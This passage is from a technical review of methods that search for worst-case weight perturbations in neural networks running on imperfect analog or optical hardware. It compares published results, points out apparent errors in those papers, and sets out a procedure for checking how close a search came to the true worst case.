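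SAM takes one such step on each mini-batch, computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. It ignores the step's dependence on the weights, which would add a term with second derivatives. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* works in a similar way, but under the relative limit described earlier. Its update adds a multiple of the normalised gradient to the perturbation v_l of layer l. If v_l is then longer than γ‖w_l‖, the method shrinks it to that length. By default it takes a single step, which the paper finds is enough to make training more effective. Training benefits from a moderately harmful perturbation at every update, but a safety test needs the most harmful one it can find.

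A single step can mislead because it ignores curvature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *HERO*, a training method for networks that must survive rounding, keep the second-order term:

$$\ell(W+\Delta W)-\ell(W)\approx g^{T}\Delta W+\tfrac12\,\Delta W^{T}H\,\Delta W$$

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the greatest curvature in any direction. If all of LeNet's roughly 60,000 weights move by 0.03, their squared changes add up to about 54, so the second term can be as large as about 27λ. It could be much smaller, since the sign step may not follow the direction of greatest curvature.

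The omission matters most for a well-trained network, because training has driven the gradient of the cross-entropy towards zero. Yang and colleagues show that when the gradient is exactly zero, the loss under this approximation is certain to rise by less than r only if each weight changes by less than √(2r/(nλ)), where n is the number of non-zero weights. With 60,000 such weights and λ = 1, changing each by about 0.006 might be enough to raise the loss by 1. A one-step test would detect nothing, because the sign of a zero gradient gives no direction. This is less of a problem for a margin surrogate, because training does not push the margin's own gradient to zero.

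### Repeated steps with clipping

Projected gradient descent or ascent (PGD) improves on a single step by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. After each step, it projects the perturbation onto the feasible set by moving it to the nearest point in that set. For a box, projection clips each weight's change to the range from −ε to ε.

Tsai and colleagues call their version weight PGD. It uses cross-entropy and 200 steps in the main experiments. A general form of the procedure is:

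1. Start from ΔW = 0 or from a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate at W + ΔW.
3. Move every weight by α in the direction that increases the damage, using only the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip every change to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat, measuring accuracy at intervals, and keep the perturbation with the lowest accuracy rather than the last one.

Every point the method visits is permitted, and there is no constant c to tune. Multiplying the surrogate by a positive number has no effect because the signs stay the same, but the choice of surrogate still matters.

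The step size α and the number of steps have to be chosen together. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.001, a weight needs 30 steps to go from zero to its limit and 60 to cross from one limit to the other, so 200 steps allow about three crossings. With α = 0.0001, 200 steps cover at most 0.02, so a weight starting from zero can't reach its limit. If most weights end short of the limit, the steps are too small or too few, or the gradients keep changing sign. If accuracy falls and then oscillates, α is probably too large for the final stage, and halving it usually helps.

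When a weight's gradient is zero, its update depends on the convention for the sign of zero. Tsai and colleagues define it as +1, so a weight that has no effect on the loss drifts to +ε. PyTorch's sign function returns 0, which leaves the weight where it is. Using +1 sometimes moves a weight enough to activate its inactive ReLU, but the choice is arbitrary. If many gradients are exactly zero at the start, the surrogate may have saturated.

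Plain sign steps also avoid a problem that Carlini and Wagner describe for optimisers with momentum, which carry part of each earlier step into the next. Clipping changes the current point but not the stored momentum. A weight held at its limit can therefore accumulate outward momentum and take many steps to reverse direction after its gradient reverses. This did little harm in their own tests on digits. With the logit-based surrogate, all three methods they compared always succeeded, and the average change needed, in Euclidean length, was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with a change of variables and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The last method can get stuck because a variable well outside its range has zero gradient.

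Those tests kept pixels within their valid range, while a separate penalty controlled the size of the change. They are fair evidence about clipping as a technique, but weaker evidence about which method finds the worst corner of the box that bounds a weight perturbation.

### F-LWC and its missing clip

LWC runs a full optimisation for each c, so many evaluations take a long time. Yan and colleagues therefore added a faster variant, F-LWC, in 2023. It starts from ΔW = 0, takes sign steps of size η to lower the surrogate, and makes th_g/η passes through the data, which is ten passes when th_g = 0.03 and η = 0.003. A larger η saves time but reduces precision. With η = th_g and a single batch, the method becomes the one-step solution for a box constraint.

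According to the paper's prose, the perturbation grows until its largest entry reaches th_g. The printed algorithm has no such stop, and no clip. It also updates the weights on every mini-batch, not once per pass. With B mini-batches, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign travels

$$\frac{th_g}{\eta}\times B\times\eta=B\times th_g$$

For 10,000 images in batches of 100, B is 100, and a thousand steps of 0.003 could move the weight by 3, when the limit is 0.03. Even if a coin toss decided the sign of each step, the weight would typically move by about 0.095, roughly three times the limit.

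The authors say that their perturbations never exceed the bound, so the code they ran probably differs from the printed loop. If they ran the loop as printed, the low accuracies they report for F-LWC were measured with perturbations from a much larger box than the bound allows. The printed loop is correct when the whole dataset forms one batch, because each weight then moves by at most η per pass.

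Adding the stop from the prose would not be a good repair. With mini-batches, the first weight could reach 0.03 after ten batches, a tenth of the first pass, and the search would end there with most other weights only part of the way. Clipping is better:

1. Set ΔW = 0 and choose η, for example th_g/10.
2. For each mini-batch, move every weight by η against the sign of the surrogate's gradient.
3. Clip every change to the range from −th_g to th_g.
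4. After th_g/η passes, measure accuracy on the full dataset.

With the clip, F-LWC is weight PGD with a margin surrogate. Instead of taking a step after each mini-batch, the search can sum the gradients of all the mini-batches and take one step per pass. This removes the noise from small batches but leaves very few steps. A weight that moves away from its original value for five passes and back for five ends where it started and has no time to reach the opposite limit, so two or three times th_g/η passes would be a more sensible budget. With one step per mini-batch, the last few batches may undo part of the damage. If accuracy changes noticeably during the final pass, larger batches or a smaller η would be better.

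### Variables that cannot leave the box

The change of variables builds the limit into the perturbation:

$$\Delta W_i=\varepsilon\tanh(v_i)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies strictly between −1 and 1, so ΔWᵢ stays within its bound whatever value vᵢ takes.

1. Start with every vᵢ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Compute ΔW from v, then the surrogate and its gradient with respect to v.
3. Update v with Adam, without clipping, until the surrogate stops improving.
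4. Measure accuracy, then set each weight to the nearer end of its range and measure again. Keep the worse result.

Carlini and Wagner use this substitution to keep pixels valid, and it works with any optimiser, including those with momentum. Its drawback is that it multiplies the gradient for each weight by ε(1 − tanh²vᵢ), which shrinks as the perturbation approaches its bound. At vᵢ = 3, the perturbation is at 99.5% of its limit and this factor is about 1% of its value at the centre. At vᵢ = 5, it is about 0.02%. A perturbation that moves to the wrong end of its range early in the search may therefore never return, although Adam's rescaling partly offsets the shrinkage. This is probably a bigger problem for weights than for pixels, since the worst weight perturbations tend to lie at or near the corners. Very large values of v combined with a poor result are a sign of this problem, and the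 usual remedy is to restart with a lower learning rate.

### Solvers with built-in constraints

Quasi-Newton methods estimate curvature from how the gradient changes between steps, and use it to choose better steps. One of them, L-BFGS-B, accepts a separate lower and upper limit for every variable. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar and colleagues (2017) measured how sharp a minimum was by running ten iterations of L-BFGS-B to find a high loss in a small box around the trained network. Their limit for each weight is ε(|wᵢ| + 1), which is partly absolute and partly relative, so their results do not transfer directly to a box with equal sides. L-BFGS-B compares successive gradients, so it needs the same images for every evaluation. If its step search fails after one or two iterations, the usual causes are changing batches, random layers such as dropout, or kinks in the margin.

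Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and uses momentum. At set checkpoints, if too few of the recent steps have improved the objective, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. None of these rules are specific to images, so the same code can search over weights with little change. Because Auto-PGD compares the surrogate's value from one step to the next, it again needs a fixed set of images.

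PyGRANSO, the solver in the NCVX package described earlier, takes the surrogate as the objective and max|ΔW| − th_g ≤ 0 as a constraint, and adjusts the balance between them as it runs. Unlike a fixed number of Adam steps, it decides when to stop by testing both the constraint violation and the remaining scope for improvement. A plain box does not need a solver this complex, and the maximum still passes its gradient to only one weight. The full version stores a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For LeNet's 60,000 weights, that is 3.6 billion numbers, or about 29 gigabytes in double precision, so a larger network needs the limited-memory setting. The solver is more useful for limits that clipping cannot enforce, such as a cap on the combined error of a group of cells whose faults have a common cause.

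### Choosing a method

For an ordinary per-weight bound, clipped sign steps are a good method to try first because they take little computation, have few settings, and always keep the perturbation within the bound. Running a second method from the perturbation they produce takes little extra computation and sometimes finds a more damaging one. Whichever method is used, checking max|ΔW| directly before measuring accuracy confirms that the perturbation is within its bound.

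| Method | Suitable when | Settings to watch | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | A rough estimate is enough, or the search runs inside training | None beyond the bound | Several smaller steps do far more damage |
| Clipped sign steps (weight PGD, or F-LWC with the clip) | The bound applies to each weight separately | Step size, number of steps, batch size | Many weights stop short of the limit; accuracy bounces |
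| Auto-PGD | Tuning the step by hand is impractical | Number of steps | The images change between steps |
| LWC | The aim is to reproduce the published method | c, learning rate, passes through the data | Size jumps as c changes, or ends far below the bound |
| Threshold penalty | The objective contains other penalties as well | c | Weights settle outside the box because c is too large |
| ΔW = ε·tanh(v) | The optimiser has momentum and clipping upsets it | Starting point, learning rate | Large v, tiny gradients and little damage |
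| L-BFGS-B | The network is small and full-dataset gradients are affordable | Number of iterations | The step search fails almost at once |
| PyGRANSO | Clipping cannot enforce the constraint | Tolerances, memory | The constraint remains violated, or memory runs out |

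## What published searches found

Most of the published evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who in 2022 ran three searches on six combinations of network and dataset. Each weight could change by up to 0.03. LeNet and ConvNet used 4-bit weights, and the larger networks used 8-bit weights. One search drew 100,000 random perturbations and recorded the lowest accuracy. The other two used gradients. Weight PGD takes steps in the direction of the gradient's sign to increase the cross-entropy, and LWC uses Adam to reduce a margin surrogate, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

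| Network and dataset | Unperturbed accuracy (%) | Lowest random draw (%) | Weight PGD (%) | LWC (%) | Time for random draws | Time for weight PGD | Time for LWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12 | 97.34 | 13.44 | 7.35 | 15 hours | 3.3 min | 5.5 min |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 60.12 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 45 hours | 4.2 min | 6 min |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14 | 88.77 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 90 hours | 13.3 min | 20 min |
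| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23 | 25.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 10 days | 40 min | 60 min |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75 | 43.98 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 160 days | 33 hours | 48 hours |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 218 days | 42 hours | 64 hours |

Random testing was also a poor guide to which network is safer. On ImageNet, VGG-16 lost at most 5 points of accuracy in 100,000 random draws and ResNet-18 lost up to 26, but LWC reduced the accuracy of both to almost zero. Random errors mostly cancel, so a loss of 26 points suggests that a change of 0.03 is large for many of ResNet-18's weights.

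The times for LWC probably don't include the search for the constant c. If each of LeNet's 500 iterations is a full pass through the data, 5.5 minutes works out to 0.66 seconds per pass. Measuring accuracy alone took 0.54 seconds, which would leave no time to repeat the run with other values of c.

All of these measurements date from 2022. Qin and colleagues restated the finding in March 2026 without new ones. They call the harmful combinations "rare but plausible", which is hard to reconcile with the group's own estimate that they occur with probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

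### Why weight PGD stopped at 10%

On five of the six pairs, weight PGD's accuracy is exactly one divided by the number of classes. The network was more likely giving every image the same answer than guessing at random, which is the comparison Yan and colleagues make. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so a constant answer scores exactly 10.00%, as both CIFAR-10 networks did under weight PGD. Random guesses would typically miss that figure by about 0.3 percentage points and match it exactly in about one of 75 attempts.

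The results of Tsai and colleagues, who devised weight PGD, support this reading. In 2021 they ran it for 200 steps on a digit classifier with four fully connected layers. With no special training, the network's accuracy was 70.32% at a bound of 0.001, 19.01% at 0.005, 9.74% at both 0.008 and 0.01, and 8.92% at 0.02. The standard test set of 10,000 digits contains 974 eights and 892 fives, so a network would score exactly 9.74% by always answering "8" and 8.92% by always answering "5". On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 58.73% to 13.08% at a bound of 0.001, then stayed at 10% as the bound rose from 0.0019 to 0.0025.

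A single weight perturbation can easily make a classifier give every image the same label. The inputs to the last layer are usually non-negative because they have passed through a ReLU, so raising all of one class's weights in that layer raises that class's logit for every image.

To push accuracy below 10%, a search must also make the network misclassify the class it now always predicts, and cross-entropy provides little gradient for doing so. Suppose a network answers "cat" with 99% probability for each of 100 images, ten from each of ten classes. Only the ten cat images are classified correctly. Under cross-entropy, an image's influence on the gradient is one minus the probability of its true class, so each of the 90 misclassified images has an influence of almost 1 and each cat image has 0.01. Together, the misclassified images outweigh the cat images by about 900 to 1. Raising the cat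 logit further increases the loss on the misclassified images, but it also makes the cat images harder to misclassify. With the clipped margin, images that are already misclassified have no influence, so only the cat images determine the next step.

### Surrogate or solver

This argument suggests that LWC did better because of its surrogate, but the table above cannot prove it, because LWC and weight PGD also differ in their optimiser and in how they enforce the bound. Yan and colleagues list LWC's settings for each network but not weight PGD's, and they do not describe how they slightly modified weight PGD.

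F-LWC, the faster method from 2023, is an intermediate case because it combines sign steps with the margin surrogate. Yan and colleagues tested it on four of the six pairs.

| | Weight PGD | F-LWC | LWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Cross-entropy | Margin | Margin |
| Steps | Sign | Sign | Adam |
| LeNet, digits | 13.44% | 11.31% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 1.51% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 2.03% | 0.00% |
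| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

F-LWC went far below 10% on both CIFAR-10 networks and took about 30% less time than weight PGD. The surrogate is the most likely reason weight PGD did worse, since these results rule out sign steps and extra computation.

The LeNet results fit this explanation less well. The test set contains 1,135 ones, so always answering "1" would score 11.35%, and F-LWC reached 11.31%. F-LWC seems to have stopped at a point where the network gives nearly the same answer to every input, despite using the margin. LWC reached 7.35% with the same surrogate, so the solver or its settings may matter too. The difference may also be noise, because LWC's result has a standard deviation of 3.70 points across three trainings of the network.

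F-LWC's printed algorithm omits the clip, which raises a more serious doubt. If the code omitted it too, the 1.51% and 2.03% figures would not be comparable with the others.

None of these papers reports a controlled test, which would run each surrogate with each solver on the same images for the same number of steps, then check max|ΔW|. Judging by the published times, the four runs would take less than half an hour on LeNet or ConvNet, excluding tuning.

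F-LWC also found a lower accuracy than LWC on ConvNet. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to LWC's need for extensive tuning and say that their 2022 values may not be the best LWC can reach. If F-LWC stayed within the bound, ConvNet's worst-case accuracy is below the 4.27% published in 2022.

The difference between 10% and 0% accuracy hardly matters to an engineer, since a chip with either is useless. It would be more useful to know which search works best at tight bounds, where accuracy is just starting to fall, but Yan and colleagues compare the methods only at a bound of 0.03.

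### How the worst-case LeNet fails

Yan and colleagues also found that the worst-case LeNet classifies almost all zeros, twos, threes and sixes as "1", along with about 90% of the fours, fives and nines, 80% of the eights and 60% of the sevens. It classifies only about 40% of the actual ones correctly and labels most of the rest "2". These errors on the ones bring its accuracy below the 11.35% it would get by always predicting "1".

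A network with very low accuracy must still distinguish some classes. For example, it could get every image wrong by answering "2" for ones and "1" for everything else, but it would have to recognise the ones.

The network's average confidence, meaning the softmax probability of the class it chooses, is also higher on wrong answers (0.90) than on correct ones (0.47). A safety check that rejects low-confidence answers would discard many of the correct answers and keep most of the wrong ones. Counting how often the network gives each answer would work better, because a sudden excess of 1s is easy to notice.

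The search changed a larger share of the weights in the convolutional layers and the last layer than in the other layers, probably because those weights affect accuracy more.

### Tighter bounds

Yan and colleagues also looked for the largest bound at which worst-case accuracy stays within 5 points of normal. The accuracies are averages over three training runs of each network.

| Network and dataset | Largest acceptable bound | Unperturbed accuracy | Worst accuracy found at that bound |
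|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 0.009 | 99.12% | 97.31% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 86.47% | 82.01% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 95.60% | 92.11% |

For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, worst-case accuracy was below 20% even at a bound of 0.001, and Yan and colleagues consider any tighter bound impractical. Write-verify could meet the other bounds, but programming the chip would take a very long time.

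Yan and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more vulnerable because errors build up from layer to layer, but these results count against that. At tight bounds, where the comparison is more informative, the deeper ResNet-18 tolerates larger errors than ConvNet. They cite accuracies of 0.00% for ResNet-18 and 4.27% for ConvNet at a bound of 0.03, but both networks' accuracy has already collapsed at that bound, and under F-LWC ResNet-18 has the higher accuracy. The networks also differ in architecture, number of bits and probably the scale of their weights, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth.

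The paper's conclusion about rounding is weak for a similar reason. The paper claims that storing weights and activations with few bits does not improve the worst case, because every network tested stored them this way and still failed. These results show that rounding does not prevent failure, but finding out whether it helps or harms would require an unrounded network for comparison.

If LWC misses a more harmful perturbation, the true acceptable bound is tighter than the published one. LeNet kept 97.31% accuracy at a bound of 0.009, while the fully connected digit classifier of Tsai and colleagues fell to 19.01% at 0.005. The networks' weights may have different scales, or LWC may be less effective at tight bounds. Running both searches on both networks would help separate these explanations.

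For safety-critical products, Yan and colleagues suggest measuring the accuracy of every chip after programming instead of testing a random sample. This is sensible whatever the true worst case is, because it tests each chip with the errors it has. The test would have to be repeated if the conductances drift.

### Training against the search

The same search can be used during training to try to make the network tolerate the errors the search finds. Yan and colleagues call this adversarial training. It works like SAM, but runs a full worst-case search for each mini-batch instead of a single step. They compare it with noise training, which adds random errors. The table gives worst-case accuracy at a bound of 0.03, with standard deviations over three training runs. The 2022 and 2023 versions agree on every column except noise training.

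| Network and dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Noise training, 2022 version (%) | Noise training, 2023 version (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 7.35 ± 3.70 | 18.58 ± 0.80 | 81.58 ± 0.80 | 98.26 ± 1.05 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27 ± 0.33 | 63.71 ± 3.76 | 3.71 ± 3.76 | 67.09 ± 3.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 32.84 ± 17.20 | 2.84 ± 1.20 | 34.84 ± 13.20 |
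| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 3.57 ± 3.48 | 3.57 ± 3.48 | 7.41 ± 8.10 |

Adversarial training almost restored LeNet's normal accuracy and helped ConvNet a great deal. ResNet-18 remained far below its normal accuracy on both datasets, and its results varied widely between training runs.

The two sets of noise-training figures seem to differ because of copying errors. The numbers 18.58 and 81.58 contain the same digits in a different order, while 63.71, 32.84 and 17.20 are each missing a digit in the 2023 version. It is hard to tell which set is right. Both versions describe adversarial training as slightly better than noise training, which fits the 2022 figures for ConvNet and ResNet-18. But the 2023 version also reports that noise training adds at most 10 points on ConvNet, which fits 3.71% but not 63.71%. Until someone repeats the experiment, these figures are not a sound basis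 for choosing between the two methods.

Adversarial training also raises the acceptable bound, from 0.003 to 0.005 for ConvNet and from 0.005 to 0.008 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lower unperturbed accuracy offsets part of this gain. ConvNet's unperturbed accuracy fell from 86.47% to 83.00%. Its worst-case accuracy at 0.005 was 80.71%, which is 2.3 points below the new unperturbed accuracy and 5.8 points below the old one.

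In 2023, Yan and colleagues combined the two kinds of training in a method called A-TRICE. Each update adds the loss after a single harmful sign step to the loss after random noise. The noise is Gaussian, but any value above a threshold is set to the threshold, which makes the average negative. They had introduced this noise in their paper on percentile accuracy, where their analysis implied that the noise should have a non-zero average. They claim that A-TRICE improves worst-case accuracy by up to 33%, apparently meaning percentage points over ordinary noise training.

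The most detailed figures are for ConvNet on CIFAR-10. TRICE is the method with the noise but without the harmful step.

| Error level | Ordinary training | TRICE | A-TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 85.93% | 84.52% | 84.17% |
| 0.1 | 12.20% | 34.16% | 56.05% |
| 0.2 | 3.34% | 8.86% | 16.05% |
| 0.3 | 1.51% | 4.30% | 10.13% |
| 0.4 | 0.68% | 2.85% | 10.74% |

The paper labels the error levels as standard deviations, but they probably correspond to bounds of 0.01 to 0.04, because the 1.51% at level 0.3 matches F-LWC's result at a bound of 0.03 and the paper's plots extend to 0.04. If so, A-TRICE adds 44 points over ordinary training at a bound of 0.01 but less than 9 at the usual 0.03.

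That would make A-TRICE much worse than plain adversarial training, for which the same paper reports 67.09% on ConvNet at 0.03. Yan and colleagues did not compare the two because they regard adversarial training as A-TRICE without the noise. If that were exactly true, a well-tuned A-TRICE should do at least as well. The gap may arise because adversarial training runs the full LWC search for each mini-batch while A-TRICE takes one step, or because the researchers measured the two results with different searches.

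A-TRICE's accuracy also rises slightly between the last two rows, from 10.13% to 10.74%. For a single network, true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the bound increases, so either the researchers trained a separate network for each level, or the search missed a more harmful perturbation at the highest level.

Tsai and colleagues had much less success with adversarial training. Their digit classifier, trained against weight PGD at a bound of 0.01, scored 10% to 14% at every bound they tested, including 0.001, so it had probably never learned the task. They argue that such training is difficult because the attack and the update both act on the same weights. The LeNet result suggests that this difficulty can be overcome, at least for a simple network.

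Tsai and colleagues' alternative avoids running a search during training. It adds two penalties to the usual loss, one on a limit to how much the permitted weight errors can change the margin, and the other on the size of the weights. With the best settings, the area under the curve of accuracy against the error bound was about twice that of the ordinary network. At a bound of 0.01, the network trained with the penalties scored 39.83% and the ordinary one 9.74%. The tests used weight PGD, which tends to stop once the network gives the same answer for every input, so a margin-based search might find lower accuracies for both. Tsai and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

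In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) attacked digit classifiers by changing the image and the weights together over 100 steps. Networks trained to resist altered images were at least as vulnerable to weight changes as ordinary networks. Adding a penalty on sensitivity to weight changes made them more robust to the combined attack.

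## Judging how close a result is to the true worst case

Each "worst-case accuracy" in the published tables is the accuracy under the most harmful perturbation that a particular search found. If that perturbation respects the bound, the true worst-case accuracy is at most this figure. A search that does little damage doesn't show that the network is robust, because the search may have used the wrong step size. For example, ConvNet's published worst-case accuracy was 4.27% until Yan and colleagues ran F-LWC, their faster search, and reported 1.51%.

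Low results are therefore more trustworthy than high ones. No search can go below the 0.00% for ResNet-18, but a better search might go below the 98.26% for LeNet after adversarial training. Yan and colleagues used LWC both to train that network and to measure it, so the training may have protected it against LWC but not against other searches. An imperfect search can also rank networks wrongly. If it finds 67% on one network and 35% on another, the true minima could still be 20% and 30%.

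### A checking procedure

None of these checks can prove that a result is the true worst case, but each can expose a particular reason why it isn't.

1. Save the perturbed network, reload it, subtract the original weights and compute the largest change. A value above the bound means that the result belongs to a larger box. If anything else has changed, such as the running averages that some layers update in training mode, the search has altered more than the weights.
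2. Count the correct answers instead of relying on the surrogate. If the surrogate keeps improving while accuracy stays level, the search is probably working on images that are already wrong, or on images it can't break. Try another surrogate.
3. Keep the perturbation with the lowest accuracy from the whole run. If it appeared long before the end, the later steps were too large or the surrogate had stopped tracking accuracy.
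4. Repeat the search from several random starts, with step sizes twice and half as large, and with at least two surrogates. Widely different results point to local optima or poor settings. Close agreement is encouraging, but the runs may share a flaw.
5. Give the same number of evaluations to random corners of the box and to a search that uses no gradients. If either does more damage, the gradient is misleading the main search, perhaps because a sign is wrong or the surrogate has saturated.
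6. Search on one set of images and measure accuracy on another. If accuracy is much higher on the second set, the perturbation has fitted the peculiarities of the first, and the search needs more images.
7. Run the search at several bounds. On the same images, the lowest accuracy cannot rise as the bound grows. If it does, the search at the larger bound missed something, and the perturbation from the smaller bound is a better answer as well as a good starting point.

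Random corners are a weak test for a large network. In the earlier sum of 10,000 weights, a random corner typically shifts the logit by a hundredth as much as the worst one. Two more evaluations can test the corner where every weight moves up by the full bound and the corner where every weight moves down. These may do more damage than random corners, as uniform choices did in the rounding experiment on ResNet-18.

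Another check is to run the code on a problem with a known answer. With a single image and only the last layer's weights allowed to change, the worst case can be worked out by hand, as described earlier. If a search fails to find it, there is little reason to trust that search's results on the whole network.

### Random tests and searches on 120 simulated networks

The best model for such a test is *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* by Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), which studies the optical hardware with 32 parameters mentioned earlier. The networks are neural operators, which take a description of a physical system and predict a whole field, such as the pressure at every point in a porous rock. In each of four layers, a simulated arrangement of lenses and masks does part of the computation. Each layer has eight physical parameters that can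 be off by up to a stated tolerance, including the alignment of the mask (0.3 of a pixel either way), the focus, and how much neighbouring pixels blur into each other. A "device" is one setting of all 32 parameters plus one fixed draw of small random errors in the pixels.

The researchers trained 120 networks, one for each combination of four tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. They measured relative error, which is the size of the difference between the predicted and true fields divided by the size of the true field. Higher error is worse, so the error found by a search is a lower limit on the worst-case error. Relative error is also differentiable, so the searches could follow its gradient directly, which makes the study a good test of solvers but not a test of surrogates.

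For each network, the researchers drew 1,000 random devices and ran five kinds of search:

| Search | How it works | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Random corners | Puts every parameter at one of its two limits | 200 |
| Coordinate ascent | Starts from the best corner and flips one parameter at a time | 1,024 |
| Differential evolution | Combines and selects devices from a population | 3 × 3,328 |
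| CMA-ES | Draws devices from a bell-shaped cloud and reshapes it around the best ones | 4 × 1,200 |
| PGD | Takes 30 clipped sign steps from each of eight starts | 8 × 31 |

The total is 16,256 evaluations per network. The researchers ran the searches on 64 test samples and scored the device each search found on the remaining 109 to 431, depending on the task. For the random devices, they took the largest error directly on the remaining samples, which gives random testing a slight advantage. They fixed the main measure and the protocol before the main round of experiments.

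In all 120 networks, the device found by the search had a larger error than any of the 1,000 random ones. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst random device, with a median of 1.63. The search did not need gradients to exceed the random errors, since random corners, coordinate ascent and CMA-ES by themselves reached 1.04 to 2.37 times the worst random error.

No single search was best everywhere. PGD from a point near the centre reached 97% to 100% of the highest error found on three of the four tasks for networks whose training included random devices from the box. Coordinate ascent found the worst device in 13 of 20 cases for networks trained with the 32 parameters at their nominal values. Differential evolution and CMA-ES were still improving when their budgets ran out, so the true worst errors may be higher.

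The starting point also mattered, because the simulator's gradient with respect to alignment is exactly zero at perfect alignment, so a search that starts there never moves the mask. This partly explained why the searched devices in a pilot round were so well aligned. The researchers then started the search from a slightly disturbed centre, but the worst devices were still almost perfectly aligned for most of the networks they examined.

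#### Equal budgets and 100,000 devices

The search used 16 times as many evaluations as the random test, so Roy and colleagues gave random sampling the same number on 24 of the networks. The error the search found was still 1.21 to 2.26 times that of the device random sampling selected. Sobol' sampling, which spreads points evenly through the box, did about as well as random sampling. Sampling random corners of the box came closer to the search and was within 10% of it on 8 of the 24 networks, but on four of the heat-exchanger networks the search found errors 1.52 to 1.90 times as large.

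For one network per task, the researchers extended the random testing to 100,000 devices. The largest error among these was only 47% to 68% of the error found by the search. They also fitted a standard statistical model to the largest random errors to predict the maximum possible error. On the fluid-flow task, the model predicted a maximum of 21.6%, although the search had already found a device in the box with an error of 26.2%. Extrapolating from random tests is evidently not a safe substitute for searching.

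Testing every corner of the box wouldn't have been enough to find the worst case either. When the researchers forced all four layers to share the same eight parameter values, the box had only 256 corners, and they tried them all. The worst device found was at a corner for 6 of the 18 networks, but for the other 12 the search found a worse one inside the box.

#### The four exceptions

The main comparison kept one draw of the random pixel errors for every device. In a second test, which added detector noise and other realistic effects, the researchers took the 32 parameter values from the search and measured the average error over 20 fresh draws. This average exceeded the error of the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 networks. In the other four, it was between 0.67 and just under 1 times the worst random device's error.

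For these four networks, the pixel errors changed the result about as much as the 32 parameters did. All four stayed below 1 even when the search covered eight draws at once. The comparison also puts the search at a disadvantage, because the search's result is an average over 20 draws, while the random test's is a maximum over 200 devices. Something similar could easily happen on a memory chip if the search covers programming errors but read noise is just as large. The search should then average over the noise, and the random test should include it.

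All four exceptions are networks for the same task, predicting the pressure in a cavity with a moving lid. For this task, the searched devices mostly shifted the predicted pressure by the same amount everywhere. Such a shift has no physical meaning in a closed cavity, but the error measure counted it as error. After the researchers removed the shift, the error found by the search was still 1.07 to 2.15 times the largest error among 200 random devices. The shift is a reason to look at what a worst-case perturbation does to the outputs before drawing conclusions from its score.

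#### Which training method held up

The table gives the average error on the searched device, in per cent. Fine-tuning here means 30 more passes through the data, starting from the network in the second row.

| Training method | Porous rock | Fluid flow | Cavity | Heat exchanger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel errors only | 10.7 | 49.5 | 30.1 | 4.82 |
| Random devices | 5.96 | 26.1 | 3.04 | 1.18 |
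| Random devices, smoother masks | 6.99 | 32.8 | 3.56 | 1.22 |
| Fine-tuning on random devices | 5.57 | 25.1 | 2.37 | 1.13 |
| Fine-tuning on random and searched devices | 4.35 | 21.9 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 5.09 | 25.1 | 3.96 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning on a mixture of random and searched devices gave the lowest error for every task and seed, 13% to 44% below fine-tuning on random devices alone. It also gave the lowest error under the three gradient-free searches not used in training, so the gain isn't limited to the attack used in training. No comparable evidence supports LeNet's 98.26%. The mixed method used more computation, because each searched device takes two extra passes.

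Random testing would have ranked two of the methods in the wrong order. On the heat exchanger, SAM had a lower error than the smoother masks on the worst of 200 random devices (0.53% against 0.64%) but a higher error on the device found by the search (1.38% against 1.22%).

#### From 32 parameters to millions of weights

Roy and colleagues built no hardware, and their tolerances are representative values rather than measurements of a real platform. The size of the gap also shouldn't be carried over to weight perturbations. If each of D parameters contributes equally to the error and the contributions simply add up, the worst case exceeds the average by about

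$$\sqrt{\frac{3D}{2\ln N}}$$

times as much as the worst of N random devices does. That is 2.6 for 32 parameters and 1,000 devices. For the sum of 10,000 weights and 300 draws, it is 51, not far from the ratio of about 60 in the earlier example (the formula slightly overstates what random draws achieve). Roy and colleagues offer this as intuition only, and several of their networks exceeded it. Still, it suggests that random tests fall much further short with thousands of weights, where an exhaustive comparison is also harder to make.

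The protocol is practical for a small network. At 0.54 seconds per evaluation, 16,256 evaluations of LeNet would take about two and a half hours. No compute-in-memory paper discussed here reports using a similar protocol.

### Bounds that no permitted error can cross

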